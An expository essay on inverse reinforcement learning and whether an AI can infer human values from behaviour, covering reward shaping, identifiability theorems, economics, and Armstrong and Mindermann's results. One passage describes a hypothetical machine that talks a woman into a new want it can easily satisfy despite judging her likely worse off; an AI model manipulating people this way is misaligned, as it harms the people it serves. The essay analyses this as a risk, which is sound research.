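The most important family of survivors comes from a different line of work. Engineers who train agents by trial and error often add extra rewards along the way as hints, and the hints can backfire. One simulated bicycle received a reward for every bit of progress towards its destination and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles, as Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which extra rewards are safe. Their answer was to give every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add the discounted change in potential at each step:

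R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra terms don't change the agent's choices, because almost all of them cancel when added up along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Each later potential cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This changes the return of every option from s₀ by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The bicycle would gain nothing by circling, because the penalty for riding away from the destination would cancel the reward for riding towards it.

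Suppose Φ(A) is 10 and Φ(B) is 0. Staying in room A now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and leaving room B earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 10. The table shows all four steps and the value of each action, calculated separately under each reward.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Value under true reward | Value under shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −1 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Leave A | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 |
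| Stay in B | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave B | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

An agent with the shaped rewards would still leave A at once and never leave B, although the rewards on their own suggest a strong preference for staying in A and leaving B. The 10 it would gain by leaving B is not worth the 10 it would lose by going back. Shaping lowers the values of both actions in A by 10, which is Φ(A), and the gap between the better and the worse action is still 0.9 in each room. A Boltzmann agent would therefore make the same mistakes equally often under either reward, so watching it in these rooms could never show which reward it had.

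Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying every reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change that is sure to preserve the best policy when nothing is known about the environment. In a particular environment, many other changes may also preserve it.

### When the environment changes

An observer can use either reward to predict what the agent will do in these two rooms. Problems arise when someone uses a learned reward elsewhere, but that use is the reason for learning a reward instead of just copying the agent's policy.

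Suppose the observer has stored the four shaped rewards in a list by room and action, so that choosing to leave B is worth 10. The door out of B then begins to stick, and half of all attempts to leave fail. An attempt still earns 10 on the list even when it fails, so the best policy under the list is now to keep trying the door and, after getting out, to come straight back and try again. Starting from B, this policy is worth about 38 under the learned reward, compared with 10 for staying put. Under the true reward it is worth only about 6.9, while staying would still earn 10. A machine that used this list to act for the agent would make the agent worse off, even though the list had predicted every choice the agent made while the door worked.

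The error comes from leaving out where each step ends. In the original formula, the extra reward depends on the room the agent arrives in, so a failed attempt to leave B earns 1, not 10. An attempt is then worth 5.5 on average, and staying in B is again the better choice. But if the door had always worked, an observer would have no evidence about the reward for a failed attempt.

Rawat and Rust describe a more dramatic case, in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained two systems on demonstrations of a simulated four-legged ant walking, then disabled two of its legs. One system's learned reward included facts about how the ant's body moved during training, and the ant failed completely with that reward. The other system learned a shaping term separately from the reward and discarded it afterwards. With the remaining reward, the ant learned a new crawling gait.

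The proof behind the second system requires that actions have deterministic outcomes and that rewards depend only on the state. The second assumption is true in the two rooms, and it would have been enough to identify the difference between their rewards. The gap between the two actions would be 0.9 times that difference, so an observer who knows β could work out that B is worth exactly 1 more than A. The assumption is much less plausible for people. Rawat and Rust note that it rarely holds in economics, and it would rule out caring about how an outcome comes about, such as preferring to lose an argument honestly than to win it with a lie.

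### Watching the agent in a second environment

In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two kinds of unidentifiability. In the representational kind, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment, as when one is double the other, so they differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the experimental kind, two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the observer has seen. The list of shaped rewards is an example, because it and the true reward lead to different behaviour in the environment with the sticking door. Experimental unidentifiability is a case of confounded data, which the observer can reduce by watching the agent in new environments.

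Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose suitable environments to watch the agent in can recover a reward that depends only on the state, except for its scale and an added constant. In 2017, Amin, Jiang and Singh followed this with a version in which a machine acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the machine does something the person would not have done, the person shows it what they would have done, and the aim is to keep the number of these mistakes low. This is closer to how a machine would learn in practice, because the person corrects it only when its guess about the reward leads to the wrong choice.

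Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments can be enough. They study agents that choose noisily and take account of their own future noise when planning, and they let the reward depend on the state and the action. In a single environment with *n* states and *k* actions, there are nk rewards to find. The agent's choice probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves *n* unknowns, one for each state. In the two-room example, there are four rewards and two numbers, and the two missing facts correspond to the potentials of A and B. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever value an observer assigns to each state, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the observed behaviour.

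The observer can't recover the missing facts because the agent's choices combine the reward it gets now with the reward it expects later. Agents with the same reward function but different discount factors weigh present and future reward differently, so comparing their choices helps separate the two. Suppose the observer also watches a less patient agent, with γ at 0.5. If it has the true reward, it will still go to B and stay there. If it has the four shaped rewards, it will stay in A and leave B, because it no longer cares enough about the future for the gains and losses to cancel out. The observer could therefore tell which reward the less patient agent has from one of its choices.

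A change in the transition probabilities can serve the same purpose. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. An observer could explain the same behaviour by adjusting the values of states in one environment and making a matching adjustment in the other. The theorem applies only if, in every such pair, at least one adjustment changes the value of every state by the same amount. The two rooms meet this condition, whether the observer varies the discount factor or lets the door out of B stick. An agent with only one available action does not meet it, because its behaviour would reveal nothing under any discount factor.

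The theorem would be hard to apply to people, because an observer would have to know that the patient and impatient agents wanted the same things, and exactly how patient and error-prone each was. If the agents didn't share a reward, the observer might discover this by finding that no reward function fits both. Measurement errors also matter more when the environments are alike. If the door out of B stuck once in a hundred attempts instead of half the time, the observer would have to infer the potentials from an effect one fiftieth of the size, and errors in the estimated choice probabilities would be magnified fifty times as much.

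The theorem also depends on which variables the reward can be a function of. If the reward can depend on the state in which a step ends, potential shaping in its original form changes no choice in any environment with the same discount factor. A new environment alone would therefore not reveal the shaping, and the shaping would do no harm there. It could do harm if someone used the reward to plan for an agent with a different discount factor.

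Even adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's behaviour if the agent is able to leave. Rewards of 0 in room A and 1 in room B lead to the same behaviour as rewards of −5 and −4 while the agent has to be in one room or the other. If the agent can instead take an exit that ends everything with a reward of zero, the first agent would stay and the second would leave. For a person, that constant could determine whether they find their life worth living. Choices between the two rooms provide no evidence about the constant, but a choice about whether to take the exit would.

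### Comparing kinds of data

An observer may have other kinds of evidence, such as people's comparisons of two recorded sequences of events. Skalse and colleagues compare these kinds by which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart with each. They treat a source of data as a function *f* that takes a reward function and returns the data an observer would eventually have. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the observer can never tell R₁ from R₂ with that source. One source is more informative than another if it separates every pair of reward functions that the other does, and at least one more.

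| What the observer has, without limit | Which rewards remain inseparable |
|---|---|
| All of an agent's optimal policies | All rewards that make the same actions best |
| A Boltzmann agent's choice probabilities | Rewards that differ by potential shaping, or in how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole sequences | Rewards that differ by potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, or on steps the agent can never reach |
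| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards that differ only on steps that cannot happen |

The last row seems to offer a complete solution, provided the judge evaluates each fragment by the reward inside it and ignores where it leads. It works because fragments can be as short as one step, or even empty, so the potentials cannot cancel. Under the true reward, a judge should be indifferent between one step of staying in A and nothing, since both are worth 0. Under the shaped reward, staying in A is worth −1, and with β at 1 a judge would prefer it to nothing only 27% of the time. But ignoring where a fragment leads is an odd thing to ask of a person. Most people shown a clip that ends with a child running towards a road would not judge it only by what had happened so far.

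Skalse and colleagues also find that noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. A judge who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the options. A Boltzmann judge makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the error rate shows how far apart they are. Suppose someone always ranks a holiday in Rome above one in Paris, and Paris above staying at home. The ranking does not show whether they would swap Paris for an even chance of Rome or home. If they sometimes made mistakes, their error rates would show this, but only if the errors followed the Boltzmann formula. The observer would also need to know β to measure the absolute size of the differences, because doubling every reward while halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on this exact form of noise.

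Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. Let *f*(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let *g*(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because then every reward that fits the data gives the same answer. By this test, most sources of data are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment the data came from. The main exception is the perfect judge, whose rankings are not enough when outcomes are uncertain.

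One of the largest applications so far is close to this harmless case. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. The recommended routes ran over the same kinds of roads as the trips in the data, so many other reward functions would have worked equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learned reward must match a person's real preferences if the aim is to find out what they want, but not if the aim is to imitate them.

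Inferred rewards are much less reliable in a different environment, because behaviour doesn't reveal how an action's reward divides among its outcomes (the second row of the table). Suppose someone buys lottery tickets that win one time in ten, and an observer works out that a ticket is worth 1 to the buyer on average. Winning may be worth 10 and losing 0, or the buyer may enjoy playing and get 1 either way. The choice to buy fits both accounts equally well while the odds stay the same. If the odds improve to one in two, a ticket is worth 5 on the first account and still 1 on the second.

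Skalse and colleagues prove that a change of any size can have this effect. Wherever transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, a reward function that fits all the old data can imply any average reward in the new one. For example, winning could be worth 1,000,000 and losing −111,110, which also averages 1 when the chance of winning is 10%. If that chance rose to 11%, a ticket would be worth about 11,000.

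Anyone would reject that account of a lottery player on the basis of a prior. Like Gold's theorem about learning languages, the result concerns the worst case. It shows that behaviour alone guarantees nothing in a new environment, but a mild, general prior favouring moderate rewards would be enough to rule out the absurd answer. That prior would not help an observer tell whether a buyer wants to win or enjoys playing, but observing the buyer's choices at different odds would.

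Skalse and colleagues prove that combining data sources helps when each separates rewards that the other cannot. But they find that within a single environment most sources fail to distinguish much the same rewards, so they too recommend collecting data from several environments. Optimal behaviour also limits what an observer can learn. An optimal agent that starts in B never visits A, so even an observer who watched forever would not see what it would do there. People likewise arrange their lives to avoid what they most dislike, so they seldom enter the situations that would show those values most clearly.

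### The same problem in economics

Economists came to these questions earlier and for a different purpose. In the field of dynamic discrete choice, they study how people make repeated decisions with lasting consequences, such as whether to replace a car, often to predict the effects of a policy that has never been tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that its records contain little direct evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated other tax policies. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham's team found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. Such a prediction concerns a changed environment, where two rewards that fit past behaviour equally well can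 lead to different predictions.

Economists had proved by the early 1990s that choices do not determine rewards. An observer can calculate the difference between two actions' values from the ratio of their probabilities, but not the values themselves. Economists usually solve this by assuming that the reward for one action in each state, the anchor action, is already known. This assumption supplies the *n* missing facts, one for each state, and the observer can then calculate every other reward from the choice probabilities.

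A wrong anchor causes errors that no test of fit can detect. Suppose an economist studying the two rooms assumes that staying put is worth 0 in either room. The rewards that fit the agent's behaviour are then 9 for leaving A and −9 for leaving B. These rewards predict every choice the agent has made, but they imply that it enjoys the journey to B and gets nothing from being there. If the door from A to B starts to stick half the time, an agent in B will still stay there, but the economist will predict that it goes back to A in order to set out for B again, because under the inferred rewards each attempt is worth 9 whether or not it succeeds.

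Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2026 study of people who read serial fiction online and can stop at any point. The researchers set the reward for stopping to zero and assumed that nothing in the story mattered to readers after they stopped, which let them separate enjoyment of the present chapter from curiosity about the next. Such an option is harder to find for human values in general, because we almost never know in advance what an action is worth to the person taking it. Economists have also proved that some predictions about new policies need no anchor, because they are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour.

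Economists also have to allow for what people believe, since a choice may come from a mistaken belief, like Ben's possible mistake about the can of anchovies. They usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If researchers already know what people want, they can sometimes infer beliefs instead. Professional tennis players plainly want to win, so researchers who took that reward as given could work out what the players believed about the effects of serving to one side or the other. Choices can reveal either desires or beliefs if the other is known, but in general they cannot reveal both.

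Economics and computer science use the same formula for noisy choice but interpret it differently. Economists usually assume that the person always chooses optimally and that the apparent noise comes from considerations the observer cannot see. Many computer scientists treat the noise as error. Suppose a woman who normally cycles to work takes the bus one day in ten. Under the first interpretation she has a good reason on those days, and under the second she is making a mistake. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from her record which is right.

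### Preferences that reverse with time

Nearly all these proofs assume that people discount the future exponentially, with each step of delay reducing the weight they give a reward by the same proportion. Psychologists have found that people are closer to hyperbolic discounters, who give a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where *k* measures impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example about a gym.

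Before discounting, buying a membership is worth −1, exercising at the next step is worth −16, and the benefits at the step after that are worth 30. With *k* at 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than the 0 from going home, so the person buys the membership. A step later, exercising and its benefits are together worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than 0, so the person goes home without using the membership. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

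This person's earlier and later selves disagree, so it is no longer obvious what would be best for them. Skalse and Abate define several models of how such an agent might choose and examine what an observer could learn under each. They prove that if an agent does not discount exponentially, its behaviour generally contains too little information to identify even the correct optimal policy. For exponential discounters in a fixed environment, the observer could still identify an optimal policy despite the ambiguity about their goals. The observer in these proofs already knows how the agent discounts and chooses, so the failure does not come from a mistaken model of the agent. If people do discount hyperbolically, the reassuring results for a single environment may not apply to them.

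### Keeping every reward that fits

Some recent work keeps the whole feasible set, meaning every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be good enough, instead of searching for a single answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to several people, none of whom behaves perfectly. Each person has a declared upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the observer keeps every reward function under which all of them stay within their limits.

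Suppose there are three ways to spend an evening, with nonnegative rewards that add up to 1. One person always chooses the first option, and its reward is at most 0.1 below the best. This rules out any reward function on which another option beats the first by more than 0.1. A second person with the same reward function and the same limit always chooses the second option. The rewards of the first two options must then be within 0.1 of each other, and the third cannot beat either by more than 0.1.

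Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set can only shrink as people are added, and that it does shrink when the new person has a low enough limit and does enough of what the others never did. They also show that the set approaches the rewards that would make truly optimal behaviour optimal if some mixture of the observed people comes close to behaving optimally. Even if no one comes close, the same result holds when every badly mistaken reward conflicts with at least one person's limit. Standard methods can do worse on the same data because they tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often. In some cases they stay wrong by a fixed amount however closely the feasible set approaches the right one. In the researchers' experiments, the method also did better than the alternatives on a simple grid world and on training a language model.

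The silly solutions remain. A reward of one third for every way to spend the evening is compatible with anyone's choices, so Kim and colleagues still need a further rule for picking a useful reward from the set. The method also requires the declared limits to be high enough. If the second person falls 0.3 short, a limit of 0.1 excludes the true reward, and no later observation can restore it, because the set never grows. Declaring a limit also requires some idea of what the best evening would have been for that person, which is part of what the observer is trying to learn.

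## Proofs about agents whose irrationality is unknown

The observers in the previous section knew how the agent chose and only had to work out what it wanted. Nobody knows how people choose, since they make many kinds of mistakes and repeat some of them all their lives. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an observer without this knowledge cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations would not help.

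### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer knows π perfectly. The observer could then predict what the person would do in any situation, and would learn nothing more by watching longer.

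Recovering both parts from π is like having to name two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. Any first number except zero will do, given the right second one. The proof for people is just as short:

1. Take any reward function R and any policy π.
2. Define a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
3. Given R, this planner returns π, so the pair fits the behaviour.

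Every reward function therefore fits every policy under some planner. The planner in step 2 describes someone who acts purely from habit and would do the same things whatever they wanted. Observing a policy rules out planners that could never produce it, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

Watching a rational agent in new environments reduces the harmful ambiguities, but it does not reduce this one, because π already covers everything the person would do in any environment. This ambiguity can also lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. Suppose a machine must serve someone cake or salad, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to them. The worst possible loss is 2, when the machine serves a dish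 worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A machine that always serves the same dish risks that loss. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no other method has a better worst case.

### One slice of cake

Suppose a man always takes cake when he could have had salad. Armstrong and Mindermann give a method for building three "degenerate" pairs from any policy. The method produces the following accounts of his choice.

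| Account of the man | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How he chooses | What a machine should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational hater of cake | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Salad |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Either |

In the first account, the recipe gives a reward of 1 to whatever the man does in every situation and 0 to everything else. This sounds reasonable for a single choice, but it also implies that if he locks himself out of his house, misses his train and pays too much for a coat, he wanted to do all three. Under the second account, he fails at every moment of his life, and under the third, he wants nothing.

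Most people would consider a fourth account, in which he enjoys cake but cares more about his health, and gives in when he sees the cake. A machine acting on this account might serve salad, or move the cake to another room. The account predicts exactly the same behaviour as the other three, so the observer has to choose between them on grounds other than his behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

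Results like this one belong to a family called no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method of learning works without assumptions. Usually a general preference for simple explanations is assumption enough. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then argue that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

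1. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any pair that fits into the policy. The policy therefore needs hardly more code than the simplest pair.
2. Another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy", turns the policy into a degenerate pair.
3. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

The word "much" matters here because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Suppose the true pair takes a million bits of code and the two instructions take a hundred. The indifferent pair then takes at most 1,000,100 bits. If the true pair were the shortest way to produce the behaviour, the prior could favour it by as much as 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. But if someone could write down the same behaviour in 900,000 bits, without dividing it into wants and plans, the indifferent pair would need at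 most 900,100 bits and the prior would overwhelmingly favour it.

The conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that the true pair is not close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A reasonable account of a person has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair must somehow contain such details, but the degenerate pairs don't need them, because in those pairs the person never errs or always does. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and between people, which suggests that the policy does not determine them. People have also looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding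 one.

These arguments are suggestive, but a pair that contains more information than a policy need not take more code. For example, a program that can generate every digit of pi is far shorter than a list of the first million. If human behaviour comes from wants and plans, describing those might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. It seems more likely, though, that the shortest description would be about neurons and learning, and would not identify which parts were wants.

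A simplicity prior is even less able to rule out the exact opposite of the true pair. This opposite pair reverses every reward and replaces the planner with one that does what the original would have done with the rewards reversed. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the extra code is a couple of minus signs. Which pair is a few symbols shorter could depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the maximum or the minimum. The prior is therefore not much use for distinguishing a person's wishes from their opposites.

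Someone could also design a programming language in which the true pair takes one symbol and every other pair takes millions. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the conversions above to be short, but they leave it to intuition how short they must be. Given that requirement, they prove their results about the degenerate and opposite pairs. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make the true pair the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which a man is sometimes indifferent and at other times is rational and loves whatever he does.

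Critics reply that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, which also allow degenerate explanations, such as an empty starting condition and a law that lists everything that ever happens, but few scientists worry about that law. However, physicists can test a proposed law under new starting conditions, whereas an observer cannot simply give a person a new reward function and see what behavior the same planner produces.

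### Unlimited data and human error

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, described a similar difficulty without proving a theorem. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of experiences. He considers the problem wide open, even for a simulated person making simple decisions in a toy world.

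His reason is that researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do *better* than the person, the machine needs an error model that specifies which parts of their behaviour to correct. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he writes. Accuracy cannot guide the search for an error model, because the table includes the person's mistakes without labelling them.

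Simple models of error can be enough for narrow tasks. A driver mostly wants to arrive quickly and safely, and an observer can treat the occasional wrong turn as noise. Christiano doubts that such models would work for designing a city or running a company. He also warns that a principled answer to what the brain is optimising might be "reproductive success", which is not what value learning is meant to find.

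A much simpler agent shows why a full record of behaviour is not enough to identify an agent's values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an early statement of Armstrong's result, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then changes to a second button, and changes back when the outsider presses the switch again. This describes the agent's behaviour completely, but the switch might either give the agent new wants or force it to act against wants that stay the same.

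The same question arises when someone buys a product after seeing an advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine built to satisfy people might even exploit this uncertainty. Suppose it could talk a woman into wanting something easy to provide. It assigns a 10% probability to the new want being really hers, in which case satisfying it would be worth 100 to her. Otherwise the result would be worth only 5, compared with 10 if the machine leaves her alone. Persuading her has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, which is more than 10, so the machine does it, even though it assigns a 90% probability to her being worse off.

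### How people read one another

People often work out what others want. A host who sees a guest glance at the clock and reach for her coat knows that she would like to leave, and the guest would probably confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must make these inferences using shared assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as behaving sensibly.

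Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is itself a poverty of the stimulus argument. People reliably arrive at one account of what somebody wants, although the behaviour fits many others, so they must contribute something of their own. The claim that the data are insufficient is much firmer here than in the debate about grammar, because it is a theorem about unlimited data and not an estimate of what a child hears. The claim that people reach the right answer is weaker, because two observers who share a false assumption will agree with each other, and the person they are watching may share it too. People also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, with some changing their minds after hearing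 an argument.

The shared assumptions need not be innate or elaborate. A child has evidence that the theorem leaves out, because she feels her own hunger and notices what she does about it. If she assumes that other people are roughly like her, she can use that evidence to interpret them. This assumption is more specific than a preference for simplicity, because it is about minds, but it does not have to include a list of human values. It would also explain why people understand other people better than they understand octopuses.

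Programmers may supply such assumptions without noticing. To train a clickbait filter, for example, a programmer collects headlines that people click on but would rather not have read. The clicks are recorded, but the programmer uses their own judgement to decide which headlines readers would rather have avoided. The filter may work well as long as other people would judge the headlines the same way.

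### How much has to be assumed

The weak assumption that people choose what they want more often than what they don't want is enough to deal with the worst pairs. If the indifferent account is true, either dish will do, so it doesn't affect what a machine should serve. If a cake lover would gain 1 from being served cake and a cake hater would lose 1, serving cake is better whenever the lover is more probable. The assumption makes the lover more probable, so the machine should serve cake. The same assumption rules out the hypothesis that Anna values unkindness and fails at it nine times out of ten.

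*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly how much a machine can learn about someone's preferences under two assumptions of this kind. It considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. The weaker assumption is that the viewer is a no-regret learner, which means that the average amount lost per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. A machine can then treat the viewer's most recent choice as the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the machine's total loss is at most 1 more than the viewer's, so if the viewer loses 100 over 10,000 films, the machine loses at most 101.

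But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can watch a no-regret learner and reliably work out how *much* better the favourite is than the alternatives. To work that out, they make the stronger assumption that the viewer follows the Boltzmann formula and has estimates that approach the truth. The machine can then infer the relative values of the films from how often the viewer picks each kind. Under both assumptions, the machine takes people to end up doing what is best for them, so it would conclude that a woman who has smoked for forty years has learned that smoking suits her.

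Assuming that people are mostly rational does not identify their mistakes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone faces ten kinds of decision with two options each, and always chooses the same option in each kind. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible accounts of which options they really want. If they are mostly rational, and wrong about at most three of the ten, only 176 accounts remain, and the one in which they are always wrong is ruled out. But any particular decision is a mistake in 46 of the 176, or about 26%. A machine that gave each account equal weight would infer that the person wanted every option they chose, since each choice is more likely right than wrong, and would copy all their mistakes.

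Assuming that people are roughly rational is therefore enough to stop a machine from doing the opposite of what everyone wants, but not enough for it to help the man who wishes he could resist the cake. For that, the machine would also need assumptions about which choices are mistakes. It might plausibly assume, for example, that people are more often mistaken when they are tired, or that they are right about themselves when they plan in advance, but each assumption will be wrong about some people.

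### Attempts to supply the assumptions

One well-developed proposal is Bayesian theory of mind, a method by the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum that de Font-Reaulx recommends as a starting point. The observer assumes that people do what they believe will get them what they want, and starts with probabilities for their wants and beliefs. In the case of Ben and his can of anchovies, suppose one shopper in ten wants anchovies, the rest want tuna, and one in twenty of each group misreads the label and picks up the wrong can. The probability that a shopper wants anchovies and picks them up is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the probability that a shopper wants tuna but picks up anchovies is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The probability that Ben wanted anchovies is therefore 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. If the observer already knew that Ben hated anchovies, and gave a one in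 a thousand chance that he wanted them, the same purchase would raise that probability to only about 2%.

De Font-Reaulx adds a formula for how wants depend on one another. The value of an outcome is what it is worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to a woman called Miriam, and a vaccine reduces her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 to her, if she is indifferent to the injection itself. An observer who sees her get the vaccine can infer that she wants to avoid flu. An ordinary reward function might instead assign reward to being vaccinated, which would poorly predict what she would do if the vaccine stopped working.

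These connections make isolated errors easier to spot, since an account of Miriam's view of vaccines has to agree with an account of her view of flu. But they do not rule out that Miriam wants flu and always chooses whatever would make it less likely. All the connections would still hold, with their signs reversed. The method avoids this conclusion by assuming that she pursues what she wants.

Another approach is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house. Only one unlikely hand would let Bob beat her, but he is betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. These wants are opposites in this situation, but both explain her call. If we could read the procedure in her brain, we could see whether it used the cards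 or Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, so even this evidence needs interpreting.

In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have machines learn human biases from data. This requires some starting point, and Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that researchers had used. One is to start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit observed behaviour. The other is to study people on tasks where the observer already knows the reward. If someone has agreed to find the exit of a maze, for example, the observer can learn how they plan from their wrong turns and use that to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. This assumes that they did want to find the exit, and that they plan other things, such as a career or a marriage, in the same way as a route through a maze.

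Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and concluded that the approach faced significant practical challenges. Later work returned to biases that psychologists had already described. In 2021 Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many models of irrational behaviour and found that using the wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. This is encouraging, though researchers can measure such errors only where they already know the true reward.

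Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to replace preferences with something more detailed. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, they point out that a list of preferences mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Economists have tried to remove these by excluding choices made under certain conditions, or by asking what people would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues object that somebody must first decide which conditions to exclude and what information counts as full, and that preferences cannot settle either question. Even choosing what to ask requires a theory of value. For example, to find out whether someone has integrity, you have to know that keeping promises under pressure is a good test of it.

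Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence. Such a model would record why someone cares about a thing, and would distinguish wanting company from being unable to stop scrolling. The limits are normative assumptions, so the theorem still applies, but people can read and dispute them, which they cannot do with assumptions built into a formula for random error. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

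### Small errors in the model of behaviour

Any assumptions about human error will be slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small mistake in them affects the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the two functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. They examine how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the observer's model of behaviour is slightly wrong.

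They first show that an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behaviour can allow a distance close to 1. This holds for any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann model. Suppose one woman slightly prefers cake to salad and another slightly prefers salad to cake. If the difference in value is 0.01 and β is 1, the first picks cake 50.25% of the time and the second picks it 49.75% of the time. An observer whose model is off by half a percentage point could confuse the two women, even though their preferences are opposite.

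That would do little harm if neither woman cares much about the choice. But a difference of 1 with a β of 0.01 gives the same percentages, so the observer may be watching somebody who cares a great deal about the choice and is very bad at making it. An error would then be serious.

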